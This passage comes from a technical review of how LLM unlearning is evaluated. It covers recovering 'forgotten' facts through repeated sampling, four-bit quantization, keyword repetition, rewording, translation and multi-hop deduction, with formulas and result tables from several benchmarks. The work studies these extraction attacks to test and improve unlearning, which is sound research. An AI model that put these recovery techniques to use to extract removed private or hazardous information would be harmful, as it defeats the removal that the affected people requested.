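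A negative score means that accuracy rose after unlearning. Attention shifting scores −43.9 on negated consequences, so the unlearned Llama answered about 44% more of those questions correctly than the original did. Its score on rules is −54.8, which is possible only if the original answered fewer than 65% of those questions correctly. Unlearning does not supply missing facts, so something else must have caused these gains.

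Changes in answering style are one possible explanation. A language model grades the responses, with published instructions to accept any response that contains the right answer. An unlearned model that writes longer answers or names several candidates could therefore score higher without knowing more. The original model may also have failed some logic questions by declining to draw a conclusion, in which case a model that commits to an answer would do better.

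Forms with few possible answers also make guessing easier. Chains built from Wikidata often end in a continent, and an elimination question may leave only one or two plausible candidates. Yang and colleagues, who built questions to test reasoning without shortcuts, avoided relations with very few possible answers, such as a person's blood type. Taken together, questions in the six forms reportedly have a wider spread of answers than MQuAKE's originals, but this combined measure could hide a form with only a few answers.

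Guessing would keep accuracy up after unlearning and so lower the forgetting score, which is consistent with the frequent low scores on elimination questions. But guessing can't explain all the results, because several methods sharply reduced accuracy on these questions.

### Recovering answers by sampling, rounding and repetition

The researchers also tried three ways to recover correct answers to questions that an unlearned model had failed: sampling five answers to each question, reducing the precision of the model's weights, and repeating key words in the prompt. The recovery rate is the share of these questions that the model then answered correctly.

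| Recovery rate across six methods and three models (%) | Direct, range | Direct, mean | Multi-hop, range | Multi-hop, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sampled answers | 4.0–96.0 | 46.2 | 5.9–90.8 | 50.6 |
| Weights reduced to four bits | 0.0–86.9 | 52.9 | 1.0–88.5 | 56.5 |
| Key words repeated | 0.0–95.0 | 36.6 | 0.0–93.3 | 39.7 |

Answers to multi-hop questions were easier to recover in 40 of the 54 comparisons, though the average difference was only three to four points. Results vary too widely to generalize about how much an attack recovers. For example, for Qwen3-32B after attention shifting, sampling recovered 90.8% of the answers and repeating key words recovered none. The paper does not explain this difference.

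Sampling works because a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Most benchmarks make it choose the most probable word each time, so a right answer in second place never appears. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when a user asks the same question *k* times. If *S<sub>j</sub>* is the leakage score of answer *j*, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

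which is the expected score of the most revealing answer. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of leaking a fact, 64 answers would leak it at least once about 96% of the time. They found that leakage rose sharply with *k* in almost all their tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, although the ranking of the methods generally stayed the same.

Repeated sampling also gives a model more chances to guess correctly. One MUSE question asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that even the model retrained without the article produced the right number, 669, at least once in 64 sampled answers. The six-form benchmark counts an answer as recovered if at least one of five samples is correct. A model that guessed the right continent a fifth of the time would therefore succeed on 67% of questions asking for a continent, if its guesses were independent.

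Reducing the precision of the weights is better evidence that the information remained, because the model still gets only one try. This process, called quantization, lets a model run on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

With *N* = 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.8, the step is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values would round to 0.3 and the change would vanish.

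In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization undid much of the unlearning on MUSE. Models unlearned with methods that protect general ability kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. The researchers attribute this to the small weight changes that these methods deliberately make. Unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of at most 10<sup>−5</sup>, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B at a peak rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

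The six-form benchmark gives similar results for gradient ascent and NPO, with recovery rates between 78% and 89% on all three models. Rounding also changes some answers at random, and because the recovery rate counts only changes from wrong to right, this could add a few points. It could hardly explain rates this high, so most of what the two methods appeared to remove was probably still in the weights.

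### Forgetting, robustness and reasoning

The researchers compare the methods overall on relative forgetting, robustness and reasoning ability. Robustness is 100 minus the highest recovery rate, and reasoning ability is the unlearned model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as a percentage of the original model's score. None of the six methods did well on all three measures for any model. On Llama, RMU kept 99.2% of the original model's reasoning score, but an attacker could recover up to 76.3% of the failed multi-hop questions.

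The researchers present PALU on Llama as the opposite case, scoring 93.0 for forgetting and 87.1 for robustness but keeping only 49.9% of the original reasoning score. The forgetting figure doesn't fit their main results, where PALU scores 21.0 on direct questions, 11.3 on chains and no more than 80.6 on any form. The figures may come from different sets of questions, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the lower scores are right, PALU damaged the model's reasoning without removing most of the direct knowledge, so it isn't an example of a method that forgets well but harms reasoning.

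The researchers call the pattern an "impossible triangle", which is too strong a term for a test of six methods. The results also depend on tuning, which they did separately for each method and model. They aimed for meaningful forgetting without severe damage, but attention shifting on Llama removed only 5.8% of direct accuracy.

A plausible cause of the conflict between robustness and general ability is that small changes to the weights protect general ability, but rounding the weights erases those changes. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by using a higher learning rate and changing only the parts of the model most closely tied to the forget set. This made the unlearning harder to reverse, but the results were very sensitive to the settings.

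## When the forgotten fact follows from what was kept

Most of the indirect questions described so far, such as "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?", depend on the forgotten fact itself. If the model answers correctly without guessing, it still stores that fact in some form.

A model can also lose a fact completely but retain others that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that forgets that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out the forgotten one.

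### Deducing a mother from a father and a marriage

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented a family in which Wyatt Ross is the child of Camila Flores. Suppose a model unlearns who Wyatt's mother is but retains the facts that his father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is married to Camila. A user could ask about the father and the marriage separately and conclude that Camila is probably Wyatt's mother.

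She could also be his stepmother. If the model gets each retained fact right 95% of the time, and the father's wife is the mother in 90% of such families, then the reasoning works about 81% of the time:

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81.$$

A model retrained without the fact about Wyatt's mother could reason the same way. The guessing floor for this question would then be about 81%, so an unlearned model that named Camila 80% of the time might have nothing left to remove. On the Torrance question, a retrained model could only guess a popular author.

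This assumes that the retrained model keeps the facts about the father and the marriage. If a birth announcement was the only source for all three facts, retraining without it would remove them all.

### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues argue that unlearning should also prevent this kind of deduction, and call the stricter goal deep unlearning. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *R* a set of logical rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything in *K* plus everything the rules can derive from it. A method that removes the facts *U* deeply unlearns the target *k* if

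$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

In the simplest version of the Ross family, deleting either the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father or the fact that Xavier is married to Camila is enough to block the deduction that Camila is Wyatt's mother. Additional facts make the deduction harder to block. If the model stores the marriage both as Xavier's wife and as Camila's husband, deleting one leaves the other. If the model also stores that Wyatt has a sister and that Camila is her mother, the answer can be deduced from those facts too.

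Deleting a minimal deep unlearning set blocks every way of deducing the forgotten fact, and keeping any fact in the set would make the deduction possible again. A fact often has several such sets, and Wu and colleagues' search found between 6 and 17 of them for more than half of the facts in their data. Forgetting one fact could require deleting more than ten facts.

Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing relationships. They fine-tuned four models on it, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and then unlearned 55 family facts one at a time. They measured recall, the share of a minimal set that the method removed, and accuracy, the share of other facts that the model kept. They used the minimal set with the highest recall when there were several.

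No method reached 0.8 on both measures for any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept an average of 77% of the other facts once recall reached 0.8. In a dataset of 700 facts, forgetting one fact therefore meant losing about 160 others. Even a recall of 0.8 may not have been enough, since leaving one fact from a minimal set in place can still allow the target to be deduced. When only the target had to be forgotten, gradient ascent removed it with little other loss.

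The methods received only the target fact, so this is a harsh test. A method that removed only that fact would have low recall whenever the minimal set was large. The result shows that deleting one fact does not cleanly delete the facts that imply it, which is a problem only if those facts should be deleted too.

The rules are also questionable. Wu and colleagues treat them as certain, although real families include stepmothers and half-brothers. Their printed list of rules for deducing a child omits the marriage rule used in their example, and includes two that would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. This may be a misprint. If the experiments used those two rules, some of the required deletions were irrelevant to the target.

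### Building a network of supporting facts

Wei and colleagues replaced the fixed rules of deep unlearning with a language model that judges how strongly the remaining facts support the target. They took facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph of over a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they chose 200 facts that the model already knew. One was that the footballer Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C.

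The test of each target has five steps.

1. Start from the subject, Morten, and collect the entities within three links of him in YAGO3-10.
2. Ask the unlearned model whether a given relation holds between Morten and each of these, with the options Yes, No and Unknown.
3. Keep the triples to which the model answers Yes with enough confidence, and repeat the process from the entities they lead to, up to a path of three triples.
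4. Discard any triple that does not lie on a path from Morten to Wanderers F.C. The remaining triples form the supporting subgraph.
5. Give the subgraph to a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how far the target follows from it. A rating of 3 or more means that someone could reasonably infer the target.

The measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when the model strongly favours one option:

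$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of each of the three options. A model that gives Yes 90% and the other options 5% each has an entropy of 0.57. One split evenly between Yes and No has an entropy of 1, which is the highest value that the researchers accept. The subgraph can therefore include facts that the model barely favours. When they demanded more confidence, unlearning looked more effective, because the weaker supporting facts dropped out.

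In Morten's case, unlearning raised the entropy of "plays for Wanderers F.C." from 0.437 to 1.328, so by this standard the model no longer knew this fact. But the entropy of "works at Wanderers F.C." rose only from 0.512 to 0.644, so that fact stayed in the subgraph, and the judge inferred the target from it.

The researchers adjusted the models' probabilities before using them, because LLaMA3 was far less confident than its accuracy justified. The adjustment reduced the average gap between LLaMA3's confidence and accuracy from 0.475 to 0.031. Qwen's gap was already small and fell from 0.083 to 0.067.

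The researchers also compared the judge with people on 50 targets, removing some of the supporting facts at random to vary the difficulty. Three PhD students and three runs of the judge rated each case, and the average human ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. The researchers read the judge's reasoning on the same targets and found no case where it used outside knowledge. In one case, a student gave a 0 to a subgraph of 47 triples that included the target fact itself, which the judge had noticed.

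### How far measured unlearning falls

Wei and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO, random labels, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. The random labels method trains the model on random tokens instead of the right answer. NegGrad+ is a weighted version of gradient ascent with GDR. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on retained facts. The researchers ran each method on both models, with full training and with LoRA, and presented the targets either as sentences or as questions like those in the test, for a total of 40 combinations.

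Their score is the average fall in the judge's rating *f* relative to its starting value:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_{\text{before}} - f_{\text{after}}}{f_{\text{before}}}\right].$$

A score of 1 means nobody could infer any target from what remains, and 0 means no change on average. The judge receives only the target and the model's confidence in it for the direct test, and the whole subgraph for the wider test.

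| Model, method and format | Direct test | With supporting facts | Answers on nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, NPO with LoRA, sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| LLaMA3, NPO with LoRA, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| LLaMA3, SCRUB, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5, SCRUB with LoRA, sentences | 0.715 | 0.516 | 74.6% |
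| Qwen2.5, gradient ascent, questions | 0.890 | 0.816 | 73.3% |

The score was lower with supporting facts in all 40 combinations. On average it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, a drop of a little over a quarter. Wei and colleagues emphasize the percentage drop in each combination, which exceeded 30% in more than half of them. But some of the largest percentage drops come from methods that had hardly worked. For example, the score for random labels on LLaMA3 fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007.

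The test almost guarantees that the score will drop. Before unlearning, the model's confidence in the target is already high, so supporting facts can raise the rating only slightly. After unlearning, they can raise it a lot. For example, if the rating falls from 5 to 2 on the direct test, the score is 0.6. If supporting facts raise the second rating to 3, the score becomes 0.4. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the fact that it occurred every time.

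Part of the drop also has little to do with deduction. "Works at" and "plays for" are nearly the same fact when the subject is a footballer. In another of the paper's examples, the judge infers that Robyn Miller worked at Cyan Worlds from the odd statement that he "edited" it. These cases look more like failures to remove a reworded version of the target. A better example of deduction is Bridgewater Township in New Jersey. Unlearning removed the fact that the township is in Somerset County, but the model retained the facts that it borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in that county. The conclusion is plausible, though neighbouring towns can be in different counties. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of case separately, so the share of the drop due to deduction is unknown.

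The judge must also treat every triple in the subgraph as true, even if the model has it wrong. In one case, the judge inferred that Emad Hamdy was born in the Egyptian city of Sohag because the model placed his birth in Sohag Governorate and the governorate inside the city. A person questioning the model would reject that inference if they knew that the city is inside the governorate.

In both studies, something other than the unlearned model does the reasoning. Wu and colleagues apply their rules to the facts the model still recalls, while Wei and colleagues use a judge that reasons much better than the models they test. The results show what a capable questioner could work out from a model's answers, which is a reasonable privacy concern, but not that the model would state the forgotten fact if asked.

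### FaithUn

A third benchmark, *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), separates facts to forget from facts to keep differently, using the triples needed to answer a question. The model should fail questions that need a forgotten triple and still answer those that don't. *FaithUn* defines unlearning as superficial if it breaks either rule.

In one example, an unlearning method removes from a model the fact that Tom Cruise is a citizen of the United States. The model should then also fail to answer which continent his country is in, because that answer depends on the removed fact. It should still answer that Andy Warhol was a citizen of the United States, even though the country is the same. The questions about Warhol detect whether the method has just made "U.S.A." a less likely answer to every question.

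FaithUn tests unlearning with multiple-choice questions about 200 famous people. It has 664 basic questions, each with three paraphrases, plus 1,714 multi-hop questions and 4,671 that share an answer with a basic question. Yang and colleagues found that existing methods did not meet their standard, which they attribute in particular to the shortcut. They report that their own method, KLUE, which changes only the neurons most closely tied to the target fact in context, did significantly better. The definition does not account for lucky guesses, though, and a model that has retained only that Cruise is a Hollywood actor could easily choose "North America" from a list.

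FaithUn's multi-hop questions, like the one about Jack Torrance, contain the forgotten fact, so they don't test whether a model can deduce it. The benchmark's rules also conflict with deep unlearning. Suppose the model must forget who Wyatt's mother is. The question "Who is Xavier married to?" needs no forgotten triple, so FaithUn requires the model to answer it. Deep unlearning requires the model to forget either that fact or who Wyatt's father is. No method could satisfy both definitions in this case.

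### Does deduction count as failure?

Wei and colleagues hold that a fact is unlearned only if a strong adversary can't infer it by questioning the model. This matters because someone who wants to keep their mother's identity private is no better off if a stranger needs two questions to learn it instead of one. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) sets the similar goal that no query should have more than a tiny chance of producing a response that reveals the fact. Read strictly, that goal limits each response separately, so it would not rule out two individually harmless answers that together reveal the fact.

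The opposing view follows from the retrained-model standard. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the retrained model lacks an ability, the unlearned model must lack it too, even if the developer wants to keep it. By the same logic, the unlearned model is allowed to make any deduction that the retrained model could make. Deleting the Ross marriage to block such a deduction would move the model further from the standard.

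*Heterogeneous Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding Learning and Unlearning* (2023) concerns systems that predict missing triples from numerical descriptions of each entity, rather than language models. Systems retrained without certain triples still predicted those triples much better than systems that had gone through the researchers' unlearning procedure. The researchers concluded that retraining alone does not achieve unlearning. Someone who accepts the retrained model as the standard would instead conclude that the procedure removed too much.

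This stems from a disagreement about what a removal request covers. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) argues for removing knowledge instead of the influence of particular data, because many people who want something removed have no access to the training data. Unlearning fails that kind of request if the model can still deduce the fact, and there may be no clear set of documents to leave out when retraining a model for comparison. If the claim is instead that a model no longer depends on a particular document, a model retrained without that document is the better standard, and deducing the fact from other documents does not count as a failure.

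A tester can report both whether the fact can still be inferred and whether the unlearning method left it in the model. EDU-RELAT's facts are invented, so training a comparison model on everything except the target fact would take little compute. If a questioner could infer Wyatt's mother equally well from that model and from the unlearned one, the result would not be evidence that the method left the fact behind. The inference would still matter to Wyatt because it would reveal who his mother is.

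### How much each view would delete

Under the retrained-model standard, a developer removes the influence of the forget set and leaves other facts alone. If a model fails whenever it can deduce the target fact, the developer has to delete enough other facts to block every way of deducing it, and the number of deletions depends on how many ways there are.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model could lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that they have the same father. The researchers compared three amounts of deletion on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts per model about Harry Potter characters. They deleted the target facts alone, with every supporting fact they had found, or with a minimum cut.

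A minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every known route to the forgotten fact. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts with lower confidence. If a model were 95% confident of Wyatt's father and 80% confident of the marriage, the method would delete the marriage.

| NPO with GDR | Qwen: routes weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: routes weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
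|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of deleting everything and did much less damage. But a cut can break only the routes that the developer knows about, and on Gemma the minimum cut left many routes open, probably in part because the search had missed them. Wang and colleagues found 1,376 valid routes by questioning Gemma and reading its internal vectors, while a search of their reference graph, built from the books, found 2,794.

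The score for weakened routes and Wei and colleagues' score are both called the Unlearning Effectiveness Score, but they are not comparable. The score for weakened routes also counts any wrong answer about a supporting fact as a broken route, so a ruined model scores very high. After gradient ascent on every supporting fact, Gemma scored 1.000, the maximum, for forgetting and zero for both nearby facts and reasoning.

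Deleting this much also affects people who didn't request any deletion. Removing the Ross marriage to protect Wyatt would make the model forget a fact about Camila and Xavier, and a user who found their wedding announcement elsewhere could still make the deduction.

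## Rewording and translating the same question

A user who gets no answer to "Who wrote The Shining?" can reword the question as "Name the author of The Shining." A paraphrase like this changes only the wording, so the expected answer stays the same. If an unlearned model fails the first version but answers the second, unlearning may have suppressed the answer only for the first wording.

This reasoning fails when careless rewording adds a hint or changes the question. "Which horror novelist from Maine wrote The Shining?" adds a hint that would let a retrained model guess King, and the guess could count as a leak. "Who wrote the film The Shining?" changes the question, since Stanley Kubrick and Diane Johnson wrote the screenplay. A model that still remembers King could answer "Kubrick", and the tester would record successful forgetting. Translation creates the same problem. *Beyond Cross-Lingual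 Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translator who turns "which city" into "where", which can also be answered with a country or a venue.

### Twenty-five ways to reword a question

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 types of rewording from a linguistic classification, including one that leaves the question unchanged as a control. GPT-5.4 wrote 52,916 paraphrases of TOFU's 4,000 questions, about 13 per question rather than 25, because many types don't suit every question. The researchers gave it the correct answers, which helps keep the answer the same but could also let hints into the paraphrases. They describe several checks on their translations but none on the English paraphrases.

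Some of the types are paraphrases only in a loose sense. One adds or removes information. Another replaces a name with an alias, which raised leakage slightly in Shah and colleagues' tests.

Skow and colleagues ranked the types by comparing them in pairs. For each question that existed in both versions, the winner was the version for which the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. A type that wins half of its comparisons is average. They ranked the types before and after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The examples below illustrate each type with the King question.

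| Type of rewording | Example | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Can you name the author of *The Shining*? | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordinate clause | Who is the person who wrote *The Shining*? | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Command instead of question | Name the author of *The Shining*. | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonym | Who authored *The Shining*? | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym in context | Who created *The Shining*? | 53.0% | 45.7% |
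| Restructured sentences | Consider *The Shining*. Who wrote it? | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| One word replaced by several | Who is the writer of *The Shining*? | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Passive voice | By whom was *The Shining* written? | 38.8% | 43.0% |
| Word order | *The Shining*: who wrote it? | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Questions with modal verbs came first in all three model families tested. But their lead was even bigger before unlearning, so they were probably just easier for the models. Restructured sentences gained the most after unlearning, but they still lost more comparisons than they won.

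A win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. In one published pair of prompts, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 after unlearning when the prompt began "Tell me the full name of the author born in Baku", and 0.621 when it began "What is the full name" and gave the birth date before the place. A gap this large could easily decide whether a model passes a test.

The ranking is based on few questions (only 28 for modal verbs) and covers nine of the 25 types. It also leaves out the unchanged control, so it can't show whether paraphrases leak more than the original questions do.

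### The same fact in other languages

The evidence on translation is stronger, because Skow and colleagues measured it against retrained models. Let *p* be the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers. The share of access that survives unlearning is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

If the original model gives the correct answers a probability of 0.9, the retrained model 0.1 and the unlearned model 0.3, then *R* is 0.25, meaning a quarter of the access remains. This score already accounts for the guessing floor. Zero means the unlearned model matches the retrained one, and a negative value means the unlearned model gives the correct answers an even lower probability.

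The researchers fine-tuned small versions of Aya, Qwen and Llama on TOFU in one language at a time, using 27 languages for each model. They then made each model unlearn the forget set in that same language, stopping once about 95% of the access was gone so that every method produced the same amount of forgetting in the training language. They tested the resulting models in 174 combinations of language and script.

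| Access left after unlearning in one language (%) | Same language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Worst single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.8 | 9.0 | 18.2 | 49.2 |
| Gradient ascent with GDR | 0.3 | 3.6 | −10.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | −0.2 | 8.9 | 36.5 | 75.4 |

RMU appears perfect in the language used for unlearning, but over a third of the access to the unlearned information remains when both the question and answer are in another language. Gradient ascent with GDR instead pushes answers in other languages below the retrained model's level, which suggests general damage in those languages.

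The worst language, meaning the one that keeps the most access after unlearning, varies between models. After RMU, it was Russian in 27 of 70 models and English in 10. After SimNPO, Kannada was the worst most often, but in only five models. The figures for the worst language are also less reliable than the averages. The comparison includes any language in which the original model's probability exceeded the retrained model's by at least 0.05. When the gap is that small, a random change of 0.01 moves *R* by 20 percentage points, and picking the highest of dozens of noisy scores tends to exaggerate the result.

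There are also fewer than 174 languages in which information could leak. When the question and answer were both translated, the original models had learned enough to be worth testing in an average of 54% of the other languages, and Llama had in only 30%.

Even the script of a question can matter. Skow and colleagues unlearned TOFU with Hindi questions written in Roman letters and answers in Hindi script. For a question about the genre in which the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Hindi script. The pattern held on average across 318 facts, and also in reverse, when they unlearned with Hindi script and tested with Roman letters. This is better evidence than the low p-value that Lizzo and Heck reported for Hindi script, because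 general damage to the model's Hindi could not leave the probability of a correct answer at 0.955.

### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

Unlearning in every language, the obvious remedy, harms the model. Skow and colleagues tested this remedy on nine models, each trained in six languages, and had another language model mark the written answers.

| Languages used for unlearning | Answers that fully leak the fact | Gibberish |
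|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Most of the benefit came from going from one language to three. The researchers therefore developed COVER, which chooses languages by predicting which few will spread forgetting furthest. It does not choose paraphrases.

It starts with harmless questions in every language and compares the model's internal vectors for them. For a source language *s* and a target language *t*, the margin *M<sub>s→t</sub>* measures how much more closely a question resembles its own translation than the most similar unrelated question. A large margin suggests that the model represents the two languages in a shared way, so forgetting should carry over. For a set of source languages *S* and the remaining languages *T*, the basic coverage score is

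$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}.$$

The measure counts only the best match in the set for each remaining language, so adding a second language much like the first raises the score only slightly. The full version of COVER combines several such measures, with weights learned from earlier unlearning runs.

On new TOFU requests, COVER cut the remaining access in languages not used for unlearning by 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with the average of all possible sets of three. The largest cut was from 39.2% to 28.5%. In a separate test of written answers, 27% to 29% fully leaked a fact with randomly chosen sets, compared with about 25% or 26% with COVER. The gains were smaller, at most 6.1%, on real news articles with human translations.

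These improvements are modest, and the learned part of COVER added little. For Aya and Qwen, it picked the same languages as the basic score on the new TOFU requests. For Llama, reusing the best set of languages from an earlier request worked much better than the learned part on one of the two requests and about as well on the other. The number of languages matters more than which ones the developer picks.

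### Forgetting everywhere or in one language

Skow and colleagues treat any access to an unlearned fact in another language as a failure. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark, CLLPU, with two opposite goals. Under the first, a model that unlearns a fact in one language should lose it in every language. Under the second, it should lose the fact only in that language and still answer in the others.

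CLLPU has 72,000 questions in ten languages about events more recent than Llama 3.1, the model it tests. Each fact to forget has a closely matched fact to keep. For example, a model might have to forget the damage caused by Hurricane Helene but remember the damage caused by Hurricane Milton, a storm from the same season. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all the facts in all ten languages, then unlearned in one language at a time. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

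| Goal and model | Forgotten facts, unlearning language | Forgotten facts, other languages | Retained facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget everywhere: original | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Forget everywhere: retrained | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Forget everywhere: NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Forget everywhere: SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Forget in one language: original | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
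| Forget in one language: SimNPO | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model scores about 0.15 on forgotten facts in other languages, compared with 0.77 for the original model, whether the goal is to forget a fact in every language or in only one. The low score is good under the first goal but bad under the second, because a model that should forget a fact only in Arabic, for example, has wrongly lost it in the other nine languages.

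Shao and colleagues rightly conclude that current methods forget too much under the second goal. Their conclusion that the methods forget too little under the first is doubtful, because in the other languages every method they tested had a lower average score than the retrained model on word overlap, exact matches and similarity of meaning. By the retraining standard, the methods suppressed the answers too much on average. They also lost many of the facts they should have kept, so part of the apparent spread of forgetting was damage to the model.

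Some leaks don't show up in the averages. After gradient ascent with GDR in Bengali, the model still scored 0.519 in English on the facts it was meant to forget, well above the retrained model's average. But unlearning in English left a score of only 0.009 in Bengali. A company therefore can't assume that unlearning transfers equally well in both directions between two languages.

The second goal has no retrained model for comparison, because a model trained on the facts in nine languages might also learn them in the tenth. A model that still answers in nine languages still has the knowledge, and Shao and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They present this goal as a stress test of control over a model's behaviour.

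### Average and worst-case scores

A tester who asks several versions of each question has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model leaks each fact on exactly one of ten paraphrases of the question. The average leak rate is 10%, but someone who tries all ten wordings will learn every fact, so the worst-case rate is 100%.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, argue for the worst case and count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. For *N* facts with *m* versions each, let *I<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the model answers version *j* of question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

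$$\text{Worst case} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le m} I_{ij}.$$

Adding more versions can raise this score but never lower it, so scores from tests with different numbers of versions aren't comparable.

They tested it on RWKU with the model Phi-3-mini, which had to unlearn ten people at once. Three small language models wrote nine paraphrases of each question. The unlearned model received each paraphrase twice, once alone and once after three questions and answers about facts it should keep. These examples encourage it to continue answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies.

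| RWKU plain questions, Phi-3-mini | Original question (%) | Worst case (%) | Share of original model's score: original question | Share of original model's score: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.1 | 78.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 40.5 | 68.7 | 66% | 87% |
| DPO | 28.2 | 42.0 | 46% | 53% |
| NPO | 24.4 | 50.4 | 40% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent with GDR | 0.0 | 22.1 | 0% | 28% |

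Under worst-case scoring, gradient ascent with GDR went from apparently perfect forgetting to revealing more than a fifth of the facts. NPO's score doubled, and NPO fell behind DPO. The original model's score also rose, because a single question misses some of the facts any model can produce. This doesn't explain the whole effect, since every unlearned model's score also rose relative to the original model's.

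Results on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions were less clear. As a percentage of the original model's score, NPO's score rose only from 58% to 61%, and DPO's fell from 55% to 53%. Most of the increase in these two methods' own scores came from asking more often.

Singh and colleagues also report that their paraphrases are a stronger test than RWKU's adversarial questions, on which NPO leaked 35.3%. The comparison is unfair because 35.3% is an average over the adversarial questions, while the paraphrase result is based on the worst of many attempts at each fact.

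Worst-case scoring helps explain a conflict with Shao and colleagues, who found that unseen rewordings rarely recovered forgotten facts. Average leakage on their three rewordings ranged from 3.7 percentage points below to 1.6 points above leakage on the main question. But if one wording reveals Helene's death toll and another reveals where the storm landed, the average can stay the same while someone who asks both ways learns both facts. Their models had also fallen below the retrained level on average, so there may have been little left to recover.

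Singh and colleagues introduced the scoring together with JensUn, their unlearning method, which trains a model to reply "No idea". JensUn had the lowest worst-case score of the methods that left the model usable, at 6.1% on RWKU's plain questions. On the researchers' own set of 100 questions about five historical events, it scored 0%, while RMU scored 12% and DPO 32%. These are good results against rewording, though a model retrained without the data would not refuse to answer.

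The methods were trained on five paraphrases of each historical question and tested on other paraphrases. Training for longer on the original wording alone worked about as well for most methods. Training on paraphrases therefore does not guarantee that forgetting will carry over to new wordings.

### How small error rates add up

Asking in ten wordings has the same effect as sampling several answers to one question. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of leaking a fact, the chance that at least one does is

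$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

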